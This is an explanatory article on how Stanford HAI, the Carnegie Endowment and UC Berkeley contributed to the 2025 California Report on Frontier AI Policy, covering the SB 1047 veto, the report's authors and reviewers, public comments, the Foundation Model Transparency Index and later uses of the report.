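# Stanford HAI, the Carnegie Endowment and UC Berkeley in the making of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy

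## The governor's request and the three institutions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), advises the State of California on governing the most capable AI models. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group) wrote the report, opening a draft to public comment on 18 March 2025 and releasing the final version on 17 June 2025. The group had three co-leads: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for their help on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed a bill on the subject.

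### SB 1047 and the veto

The bill was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied mainly to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training such a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a chemical or biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, who could sue. The penalty for a violation that caused death,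 injury or property damage could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Legislators had already softened the bill. An earlier version would have required developers to certify their compliance to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The industry was still divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

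In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's threshold, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller specialized model might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict rules to large models even for the most basic functions, without considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The bill partly addressed his concern about rigidity, since a state agency would have revised the compute figure every year from 2027. But the $100 million floor would have stayed, adjusted for inflation, so the law would still not have covered a dangerous model trained from scratch for less than that.

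In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" behind it, and that analysis became the assignment for the report. The term means an evidence-based study of what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading.

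### What Newsom asked for

The request appeared in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), a press release from the day of the veto. Newsom wanted the three to help California develop workable guardrails for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), focusing on a science-based analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. The release included no deadline or mention of a written report. Plans for a report and a timetable came on 11 December, in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024). The co-leads planned a draft for the first quarter of 2025, prepared "with input from scholars at their institutions", followed by a round of comments and a final report for the governor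 and the legislature by summer.

A foundation model, as Bommasani and colleagues use the term, is a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then support many applications. The European Union's AI Act calls this a "general-purpose AI model". Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. Examples for March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

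The September press release is inconsistent in how it identifies the three co-leads. The announcement itself gives Chayes's university post, but calls Li the "godmother of AI" and describes Cuéllar as a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing research. Stanford's AI institute and Carnegie appear only further down, alongside the quotations. Li wrote that her institute looked forward to a "continued partnership" with the state, and Chayes that her college stood ready to provide science and policy recommendations, while Cuéllar spoke only for himself. By the time of the draft, the Office of the Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) gave all three their institutional titles.

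Li's word "continued" referred to earlier work with the state. Newsom's September 2023 executive order on generative AI called for a summit, which the state convened with Stanford and UC Berkeley in May 2024, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024). Carnegie was not among the conveners. Stanford and UC Berkeley therefore already had a working relationship with the governor's office on this subject, and their co-leads mentioned it when they accepted the job.

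### Stanford: HAI and CRFM

Li's institute is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, or HAI. It opened in March 2019 and draws on faculty and students from all seven of Stanford's schools, according to Stanford HAI's *About* page. In 2024-25 Li was one of three co-directors, with the computer scientist James Landay and the former Stanford provost John Etchemendy. (The arrangement has since changed. In 2026 HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, Landay became its director, and Li, now "founding director", became an adviser on AI to Stanford's president.)

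Stanford HAI (2025) reported an income of $36.2 million for the 2025 financial year, with $30.3 million from "gifts and other income", $4.6 million from endowments and $1.4 million from sponsored research. Companies can also join as affiliates, and the consulting firm Accenture became the first in 2022.

The computer scientist Percy Liang directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which is part of HAI. CRFM describes itself as an HAI initiative for the study, development and deployment of foundation models. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the center began in August 2021 with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. Its researchers build models, test other people's, and work on policy. Stanford HAI counts the California report among the achievements of both HAI and CRFM.

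The center's own support comes partly from the industry it studies. Stanford CRFM lists Google, the McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures and HAI itself as supporters. It also thanks Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller companies for free use of their models or for computing power. The center depends on access to closed models because its researchers cannot test them otherwise. It is harder to see a single commercial interest in the list, because the donors include companies from both sides of the fight over SB 1047.

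### Carnegie and Berkeley

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a policy research institution in Washington. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910, and its funding comes from its endowment, grants and donations. Cuéllar was its president throughout the Working Group's existence and left for Anthropic in 2026. Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, worked in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, which studies how governments can manage new technologies, including AI. Ian Klaus, who also worked on the report, is the founding director of Carnegie California, the institution's base in the state. Carnegie could offer professional policy researchers, though it has no students or computer science department.

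Chayes was dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society (CDSS), which Berkeley set up as a division in 2019 and made a full college in 2023. It includes the statistics department and shares the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences with the College of Engineering. As part of a public university, it draws on state money, tuition, research grants and gifts. The relevant unit at Berkeley is the college as a whole, and it has no smaller center comparable to CRFM. CRFM is the only unit involved whose entire subject is the technology the governor had asked about.

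### What the report recommends

Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles. Policy should balance AI's benefits against its material risks (1) and rest on many kinds of evidence, including history, modeling, adversarial testing and observed harms (2). Early choices deserve particular care because they are hard to reverse, as the security flaws in the internet's first protocols proved to be (3). Policymakers can arrange incentives so that rules protect consumers, use industry's expertise and recognize companies with good safety practices (4). Developers should disclose more because they are opaque on important matters (5), and the tools for this include whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information (6). An adverse event reporting system, like those for aviation incidents and vaccine reactions, should collect evidence of harm after a model's release (7). The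 threshold that decides which companies or models a rule covers should fit the rule's purpose, and policymakers should be able to change it (8).

The report's general attitude is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so a government should listen to them, but somebody independent has to be able to check what they claim. The argument rests mostly on two historical cases. Tobacco companies had their own research confirming that smoking was harmful, and oil companies had climate models that proved accurate, but both told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Some commenters on the draft still found the comparison unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testers. That is a fair point about the companies' conduct so far, but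 it weakens the case for verification less, because that case depends on their private knowledge and commercial incentives and doesn't require anyone to have lied.

The other central idea is evidence-generating policy, which means rules meant to produce information about AI, such as disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. It responds to what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless measures, but if it waits for better evidence it may act too late. Rules that generate evidence let it act now while it learns what else to do. Under incident reporting, for example, developers would have to report a narrow, well-defined set of harms, users could report voluntarily, and the agency in charge would widen or adjust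 the criteria as reports came in. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency is often insufficient by itself. The value of incident reporting also depends on the agency's capacity to read and investigate what it receives.

On thresholds the report comes close to Newsom's own objection to SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on training compute alone, because it predicts risk poorly and takes no account of how widely people use a model. If lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter, with closer scrutiny for the models it catches. (They describe SB 1047's threshold as one of money. The enrolled bill had a test of compute as well.)

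The trajectory analysis, which Newsom had said was missing, is a small part of the report. The sections on current capabilities, current risks and changes since the veto take up about four of the 38 pages of main text and rely heavily on Bengio's review. They say that models had recently improved by using more computing power when answering, and that AI agents had become more capable. The report also concludes that evidence had grown, even since the March draft, that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and that people could lose control of AI systems. But most of the pages are about how to design policy, a subject on which a law professor or a political scientist has as much to offer as a computer scientist.

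The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues neither for nor against any particular bill, so it does not judge whether Newsom was right to veto SB 1047. It favors several measures that were in the bill, including outside audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports. None of its eight principles corresponds to the bill's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing dangerous models. The report also leaves out AI's effects on labor and the environmental effects of data centers, and it does not try to cover every way of misusing AI. It attributes these limits to its reading of Newsom's request as mainly about frontier models.

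That request went to three named people, and the report includes a statement that it does not represent their institutions' positions. But Li and Chayes involved their institutions on the first day, and the co-leads had counted on colleagues' help since at least December 2024. This raises the question of what Stanford, Carnegie and Berkeley contributed.

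## Who wrote, reviewed and published the report

The report has 23 authors. According to the affiliations beside their names, 14 were at Stanford, five at UC Berkeley and four at Carnegie. One of the four at Carnegie, the internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain, was also at Harvard.

### The authors

| Role | Stanford | UC Berkeley | Carnegie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-leads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
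| Lead writers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Senior advisors | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Writing and editing group | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| All authors | 14 | 5 | 4 | 23 |

The report lists names by role. The lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie, come first, followed by the writing and editing group in alphabetical order, then the senior advisors, then the co-leads.

Several of the Stanford contributors had ties to HAI and CRFM. Bommasani was first author of CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose. Stanford's two advisors were Liang, CRFM's director, and Daniel Ho, a law professor and senior fellow at HAI. Carnegie's page for Bommasani and colleagues lists Zittrain as a nonresident scholar in the same program as Singer. Klaus was Carnegie's only member of the writing group. Berkeley's advisors were the computer scientists Dawn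 Song and Joseph Gonzalez. Berkeley's Meredith Lee and Inioluwa Deborah Raji joined the writing group.

Counting people by affiliation leaves out their earlier careers. Cuéllar is counted under Carnegie, but he had been a professor at Stanford and had led its Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, so two of the three co-leads had long Stanford ties.

The table suggests that Stanford supplied most of the labor, while Carnegie contributed few people but had one in every role. Berkeley had no lead writer. The report does not identify who wrote each section, so the table can't show how much each institution shaped the text. The ten Stanford members of the writing group may have drafted whole sections or only corrected a few pages each, and Singer may have written more than several of them combined.

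### The reviewers

Of the 24 named reviewers who read the draft, ten were from Berkeley, four from Harvard, one from Stanford and nine from elsewhere. None were from Carnegie. Berkeley supplied twice as many reviewers as it did authors, so its most visible contribution was reviewing the draft.

Bommasani and colleagues call this an "external" expert review. The reviewers were outside the Working Group, but 11 of the 24 worked at a co-lead's university. This makes the review a weaker check than "external" suggests, though the comments could still have value, since academics often criticize their colleagues' work. Bommasani and colleagues do not say what the reviewers objected to or how much of their advice was taken.

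Three of the reviewers had ties to the policy lab of CITRIS, a University of California research institute. CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state’s AI working report* names them as Brandie Nonnecke, the lab's director, and two affiliates, David Evan Harris and Jessica Newman. Another reviewer, Jason Elliott, moderated the launch event in July 2025, according to Bay Area Council's *Council Hosts Release of Landmark AI Report*.

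### From the December plan to the March draft

HAI published the co-leads' December 2024 update on its website as an announcement. In it, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models planned to review recent research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The co-leads also wrote that they might hold workshops, in person or online, after releasing the draft. Bommasani and colleagues later described feedback from written submissions, an internal review and the expert reviewers, but did not mention workshops.

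The draft came out on schedule on 18 March, on the Working Group's own website, and anyone could comment through an online form until 8 April. The form required only an email address and had five broad, optional questions: which parts of the draft were useful, what would affect California's path on AI, where scientists struggled to agree, how frontier AI could benefit Californians, and what else the authors should read. The Working Group promised not to publish individual answers or attribute them to anyone. This may have encouraged frankness, but it also means that outsiders can compare criticisms of the draft with the final text only where the critics published their own comments.

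Early reactions were mostly friendly. CalMatters reported that Senator Wiener was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53, his new, narrower bill. A lobbyist for the Computer & Communications Industry Association praised the draft's attention to existing law. But Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, thought the draft mainly took a wait-and-see approach and asked for recommendations that legislators could act on. CalMatters also noted that the draft omitted two earlier state reports on generative AI, one about its benefits and risks and the other about vulnerable communities. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) describes a split among supporters of strict safety rules. Some backed the proposals, including third-party audits, while other critics of the industry wanted tougher compliance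 rules.

### What commenters wanted and what changed

The Working Group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. Bommasani and colleagues summarize the criticisms without naming the critics and say they disagree with many of them.

Some commenters found the idea of evidence-based policy confusing or could not tell what the Working Group's job was. Others objected that the draft did not define an "adverse event" precisely, and worried about the cost of reporting such events. Commenters agreed that compute thresholds had serious flaws, but some called the thresholds necessary while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. Others doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI at all.

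The authors made changes in every main section. They added evidence on risks that had appeared since March, including safety reports by AI companies, and more on how state policy relates to federal policy. They put more emphasis on starting incident reporting with a narrow definition, so that reports would not overwhelm an agency. They criticized thresholds based only on training compute more strongly. They also wrote that disclosure rules should have a clear purpose, and raised the possibility of whistleblower protection for people who are not employees. None of the changes they list reverses a recommendation.

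The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, warned in its published submission (CDT, 2025) that a law forcing companies to disclose information could violate the First Amendment, since courts may treat forced disclosure as compelled speech. The final report addresses this problem, advising that a mandate is more likely to survive in court if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. Other commenters may have raised the same point, so the passage may not be due to CDT alone.

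Two other CDT requests do not appear in the authors' list of changes. CDT wanted the authors to consider how to get developers to let qualified outside evaluators test models before release, because the draft's protections for independent researchers did not cover such tests. It also proposed that developers update their disclosures at regular intervals. It argued that companies now change existing models often, and that many small updates can add up to a large change in risk even if none of them seems to warrant a new safety report.

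The whistleblower section is the clearest case of advice that the authors did not take. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected to a passage about employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks company policy but no law. They feared that lawmakers would read the breach of policy as a condition for protection, which would let a company reduce its exposure by having weak safety policies or none. They offered replacement wording based on federal law, which protects a person who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also asked the authors to mention California's existing whistleblower law, which covers private employees who report lawbreaking, and to suggest a government hotline or office for reports about AI.

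None of this made it into the section. The final version still describes the gap in terms of conduct that poses a risk and violates company policies. This seems to be meant as an example, not a legal test, and the report goes on to suggest protection for a broader range of activities. But the fix would have taken one sentence, and it is odd for a report for California to leave out the state's own law.

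Critics also objected to the report's treatment of liability. In a separate submission under the same title, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the companies are also legally liable for it. The final version still suggests insurance as an incentive without adding that condition. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticizes the report for having no substantive discussion of liability, and compares Newsom's decision to commission it with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The complaint about liability is stronger than the charge of delay, because Wiener was already using the March draft for SB 53.

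The final report's advice on thresholds is much the same as that of some of its critics. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, called training compute an excellent first filter, to use alongside tests of what a model can do, and wanted a capable body to keep the definitions up to date. The final report is less positive about compute.

Groups representing developers asked for different changes. AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* questions the need for new rules where existing laws may be enough, and asks the Working Group to recommend open-source AI as a way to address wider governance problems. The Working Group expanded its discussion of open models but kept it within the section on transparency. The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, thought the draft put too much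 weight on disclosing training data and too little on testing how AI performs in use. Its letter calls the Working Group "the agency" and mentions "medical product sponsors", so parts of it were probably first written as comments on health care.

The Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for communities of color, wanted ordinary users to be able to report harm and wanted the state to collect their reports in a database. It argued that a regulator can learn little from one bad answer by a mental health chatbot, but that many similar reports could reveal a pattern of discrimination. The final report recommends letting users report voluntarily. The authors list no change in response to the institute's other main request, that developers design models together with the communities the models affect.

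Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency and said it already followed many of the recommendations. It added that not all frontier companies had a safety policy or published their tests, because no rule required them to. Anthropic was supporting disclosure rules that it would have had to obey, although they would have required less change from it than from a competitor that disclosed nothing.

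### Where the final version appeared

When the final version came out on 17 June, Governor Gavin Newsom's office presented it as a contrast to President Trump's spending bill, which then included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (*As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025). The press release names Li, Cuéllar and Chayes among the authors, with their institutional titles, but none of the other 20.

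On the same day, Bommasani uploaded the text to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. The report is in the "Computers and Society" category, and its record lists all 23 people, with a note that the Working Group wrote it.

Carnegie published the report on its website as research, under the Technology and International Affairs Program and Carnegie California. The page lists every author but has biographies only for the four with Carnegie posts. It also appears on Carnegie's Europe and China sites. Stanford's RegLab, which studies regulation and governance, posted the report with the authors' own summary. A center at the Harvard Kennedy School lists the report among its publications and cites the arXiv version. Readers could take the report for a state document, an academic paper or a Carnegie study, depending on where they found it.

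### The disclaimers

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had a disclaimer from the start. In its December update, it described its work as "scholarly work from each of the co-leads" that did not represent their institutions' positions. It repeated this in the March feedback form. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues add that their affiliations are listed only for identification and that they acted independently. Carnegie's page also carries a notice that Carnegie "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues".

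These statements are about opinions and do not rule out a large institutional contribution of staff time, reviewing and publicity, for which there is strong evidence. Carnegie's notice is especially uninformative about its contribution because the same notice would apply to a study that Carnegie had planned and written entirely by itself. The Institute for Law & AI, one of the commenters, also published its staff's submissions under the title "LawAI's Comments" with a note that they did not reflect the institute's views.

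The claim of independence is harder to assess. It is plausible if it means that no university or think tank dictated the conclusions, and nothing in the drafting history contradicts that. But Singer and Klaus worked for Carnegie, whose president was a co-lead, so they were hardly independent of it in the everyday sense. Phrases like "for identification only" also do little to stop others from using an institution's name to lend a report authority. The California governor's office, for instance, gave the co-leads' titles without the disclaimer when it released the draft and the final version.

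The report does not state who paid for the authors' time, and the governor's press releases on the draft and final versions do not mention a state contract or budget for it. The authors' regular employers may have kept paying their salaries while they worked on it, which would make staff time the institutions' largest financial contribution, but no published account confirms this.

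## Earlier research and positions the authors brought with them

Many of the report's recommendations predated the Working Group. Some of the report's authors had argued for years that AI developers should disclose more, and at Stanford they had built the scoring system that produced its main figures on how little developers disclose. Others had written on incident reporting, audits or extreme risks, and Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

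### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, such as the energy used to train their flagship model. Each yes earns a point, and the average score in 2024 was 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the questions of the 2023 and 2024 editions into three groups: 32 about the resources that go into a model, 33 about the model itself and 35 about its distribution and use.

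Averages for a narrower area are calculated the same way. If an area has five questions, 14 developers can earn at most 70 points in it, so a combined 21 points would be an average of 30 percent. Every question counts equally, and the score measures openness, not safety.

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers collected public information on ten companies and let the companies contest their scores. For the second, in May 2024, they asked developers to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because developers used these reports to publish previously undisclosed information, on an average of 16.6 questions each.

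Bommasani and colleagues use the 2024 edition of the index to show where developers disclose the least. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for risk mitigation and 15 percent for downstream impact, meaning what happens once people use a model. They name five areas where they want more disclosure, with index figures for three of them.

| Area for more disclosure | Evidence that developers disclose too little |
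|---|---|
| How developers acquire data | Index average of 32% |
| Safety practices | Index averages of 47% on risks and 31% on mitigation |
| Security practices | A RAND study of how developers can protect their models from theft |
| Testing before release | A recent dispute over outside testing of OpenAI's o3 |
| Downstream impact | Index average of 15% |

The index therefore matters most to the fifth principle, on disclosure, and to the part of the sixth on how to obtain that disclosure. The advice on thresholds and incident reporting does not depend on it. Bommasani and colleagues do not mention the overall average score of 58 or its sharp rise since 2023. Their claim of "systemic opacity in key areas" is still accurate, but legislators should also have been told that developers had recently become more open when researchers asked them to.

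The average score fell to 40.69 in the latest edition, from December 2025, in which Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36. Companies were again most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models.

Part of the fall may come from a harder test. The researchers rewrote the questions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also mentions the change of criteria, but reports large drops at individual companies, such as Meta's from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The addition of secretive newcomers such as xAI can't explain those drops. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21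 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Several companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not submit a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. This makes the case for mandatory disclosure stronger than it was when the Working Group made it, since voluntary disclosure has proved easy to reverse.

### Incident reports, outside testers and the international review

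The proposal for an adverse event reporting system came from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president and the executive branch. In 2023 it recommended such a system to monitor emerging risks from AI. Bommasani and colleagues build on that recommendation and disclose in a footnote, without giving names, that some of them also wrote it. Ho was probably one of them, since the committee's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists him as a member. The proposal's origins extended beyond the academic circle around the report, as the committee's other members in 2024 included a co-founder of Anthropic, executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and an official of the AFL-CIO, the labor federation.

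Bommasani and colleagues expect the reporting system to reveal unpredicted harms, prompt companies to fix problems before they cause accidents, help government and industry coordinate, and cost relatively little. The last of these is the most doubtful. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits will be far larger. They also cite evidence that people often fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even when the rules require it, and they suggest incentives to report, such as the limited immunity available in aviation. Their proposal to combine mandatory and voluntary reports draws on researchers at Georgetown University who did not help write the California report.

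Three of the report's Stanford authors, Gailmard, Spence and Ho, made the same case in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief dated 13 days after the report's final version. They may well have drafted that section of the report.

The report also endorses an earlier proposal to protect outside researchers who test AI models. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw could lose access to the model or be sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a guarantee that companies would not punish people who test their models in good faith. Bommasani and Liang co-wrote a paper that year making the same proposal. The report compares the safe harbor to the protection that security researchers already have when they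 look for holes in software. It argues that outsiders are more numerous and more varied than a company's own testers, and do not depend on the company for money. As CDT had pointed out, however, such protection does not give anyone access to a model before release.

Bommasani, Raji, Liang and Song helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, the Bengio review on which the California report relies. So did Bengio, Narayanan of Princeton and Newman of Berkeley, who reviewed the draft of the California report. This overlap is less of a problem than it looks, because four Californians could hardly have steered a review that brought together 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and three international bodies. The review also records disagreements, including whether AI's abilities will grow slowly or extremely fast, and the California report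 includes them.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is less neutral when it recommends that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. Two of the three sources for this are papers on open models that some of the report's authors had helped write. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, but it is a demanding standard. It is easy to show that a model can explain how to make a poison, but measuring how much this helps someone who already has the internet takes a careful experiment.

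### What the Carnegie and Berkeley authors had written

Carnegie's earlier work supplied context more than recommendations. A 2023 Carnegie California survey, with Klaus as first author, asked 1,500 Californians how they felt about generative AI. It found that 31 percent were worried and 17 percent pessimistic, while 27 percent were optimistic and 11 percent excited. The report uses the survey to show that the public was divided. It also uses a Carnegie paper by Scott Kohler on state technology law to help show that California was not acting alone.

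Zittrain's 2008 book on the future of the internet had more influence on the argument. It is a main source on the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and could not stop. The worm infected 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues use it to support their third principle, that early design choices are hard to undo.

Singer worked on China and AI governance. The report cites a paper he co-wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, on how the United States could keep its lead by spreading its AI abroad. One of the report's better arguments about thresholds uses the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had few employees but built a hugely influential model. A rule that exempted small companies could therefore miss developers it should cover. Singer may well have suggested the example, but DeepSeek was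 so widely discussed in the field by 2025 that someone else could have done so.

At Berkeley, Raji had specialized in auditing AI systems. She co-wrote a 2023 law review article on whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would work in practice, which the report cites on the design of incident reporting. Five of her co-authors on the report also worked on that article: Bommasani, Gailmard, Liang, Ho and Cuéllar. People who would later represent all three institutions were already writing together about AI regulation a year before Newsom's request. Raji also helped write a 2025 paper on making the evaluation of generative AI more scientific. Bommasani and colleagues cite it when they warn that current tests lack rigor, a warning that applies equally to the third-party evaluations they recommend.

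Song had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. She had also co-written one of the papers behind the marginal-risk advice. Her record makes it hard to describe the group as simply dismissive of catastrophic risk, though Li's views on SB 1047 alone might suggest that.

### Positions on SB 1047

Li set out those views in an opinion article for *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that the bill would harm American AI by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She also argued that the shutdown requirement would make programmers reluctant to build on open-source models, which she feared would hurt academic research. She supported AI regulation in principle, but thought the bill did too little about harms such as bias and deepfakes.

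Newsom gave the job to Li, a prominent critic of the bill he had just vetoed. The report has no shutdown requirement and little on liability, the two parts of the bill that troubled her most. She may have influenced this, but Newsom's own objections and the decision not to judge particular bills could also explain it. The report also backs audits and incident reports, as the bill did.

Carnegie's best-documented role in the dispute was as host of an online debate on whether the bill would do more good than harm. Carnegie California held it on 12 September 2024, 17 days before the veto. Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024) promised two speakers on each side. The four guests were Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Lauren Wagner, an investor and researcher who had worked at Meta and Google; Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches tort law at Yale; and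 Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who later reviewed the draft of the California report. Klaus was one of two Carnegie staff members listed with them. The event page carries Carnegie's usual notice of neutrality, and the debate's format was consistent with it.

### How much the authors relied on their own work

The report's reference list has 145 entries, and 22 of them share at least one author with the report, if the federal committee's proposal is included. Bommasani is an author of 15 and Liang of 11. Stanford's contributors worked on at least 16, and Carnegie's and Berkeley's on six each. Some works are counted under more than one institution.

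About 15 percent does not seem excessive for specialists writing about their specialty. But a passing reference to a survey counts the same as the index, which supplies most of the figures on transparency. The count also leaves out work by close collaborators. The evidence that companies deter outside testers comes largely from Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre, who did not write the report but built the index with Bommasani and Liang. Eight of the report's authors, including all three co-leads, also wrote one of the two sources for the idea of evidence-generating policy, a paper that *Science* published in July 2025.

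A critic could fairly say that Newsom asked for evidence and received the authors' existing views. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the index's creators hoped from the start that it would guide policymakers toward effective regulation.

The best defense of using the index is that there was little else to use. Wan and colleagues describe it as one of the only measures of AI companies tracked over time, and a report on transparency would have been worse without it. Its creators published their questions and scores, so skeptics can check them. The outside reviewers provided another check, but a limited one, since Narayanan had co-written six of the 22 works.

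Checking the scores does not show whether the index measures the right things. A low score means that a company withholds information the researchers think it should publish, and that view needs its own justification. Bommasani and colleagues give one for each area. On data, for example, they point to copyright, competition between developers and the danger of child abuse images in training sets. Their case for disclosure is therefore less circular than the citations suggest.

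They could have been more open about the overlap, though. A footnote discloses their part in the federal committee's proposal, but no note discloses that two of the report's authors helped create the index. Readers can discover this only by comparing the names in the reference list.

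## What each institution did with the report after June 2025

The co-leads discussed the report in public on 15 July 2025 at the headquarters of the Bay Area Council, a business group, with former Newsom adviser Jason Elliott moderating. The council liked the report because it avoided "prescriptive or restrictive recommendations", and wrote that it was lobbying for the same kind of flexibility. Six days earlier, in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Wiener had announced that SB 53 would now impose disclosure rules on the largest AI companies, drawing on the Working Group's recommendations. The report backs no particular bill, which made it easy for both the council and Wiener to claim its support. But Wiener's reading is closer to the text, since much of the report's advice on disclosure and incident reporting needs a law to have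 any effect.

### The *Science* article

On 31 July 2025 *Science* published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025). Eight people who had worked on the report wrote the paper with twelve scholars from outside the Working Group. Seven of the 20 were at Stanford, four at Berkeley, two at Carnegie and the other seven at institutions such as Princeton, Harvard and McGill.

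The article opens with the question of what should count as evidence. Health policy usually relies on randomized trials or observational data, while economic policy also uses forecasts and theory. AI policy has no settled standard and only the beginnings of a process for deciding which findings are credible or combining conflicting ones. The authors warn that this makes it easy to use a demand for evidence as an excuse for doing nothing, and repeat the report's examples of tobacco and fossil fuel companies.

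They then sort the risks by how much evidence there is. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations were already causing harm. For large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence was partial, and experts made very different predictions. The authors treat this disagreement as a reason for policymakers to seek better evidence.

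Many of the article's proposals are also in the report, including more disclosure of safety practices, a database of harms, and legal protection for outside researchers. The article goes further on testing before release. It recommends that policymakers encourage such tests, that developers work with trusted outsiders on them, and that both groups publish the conditions, such as who paid the testers, how much access they had and whether they were free to disclose bad results. This is closer than the report to what CDT had asked for in its comments on the draft.

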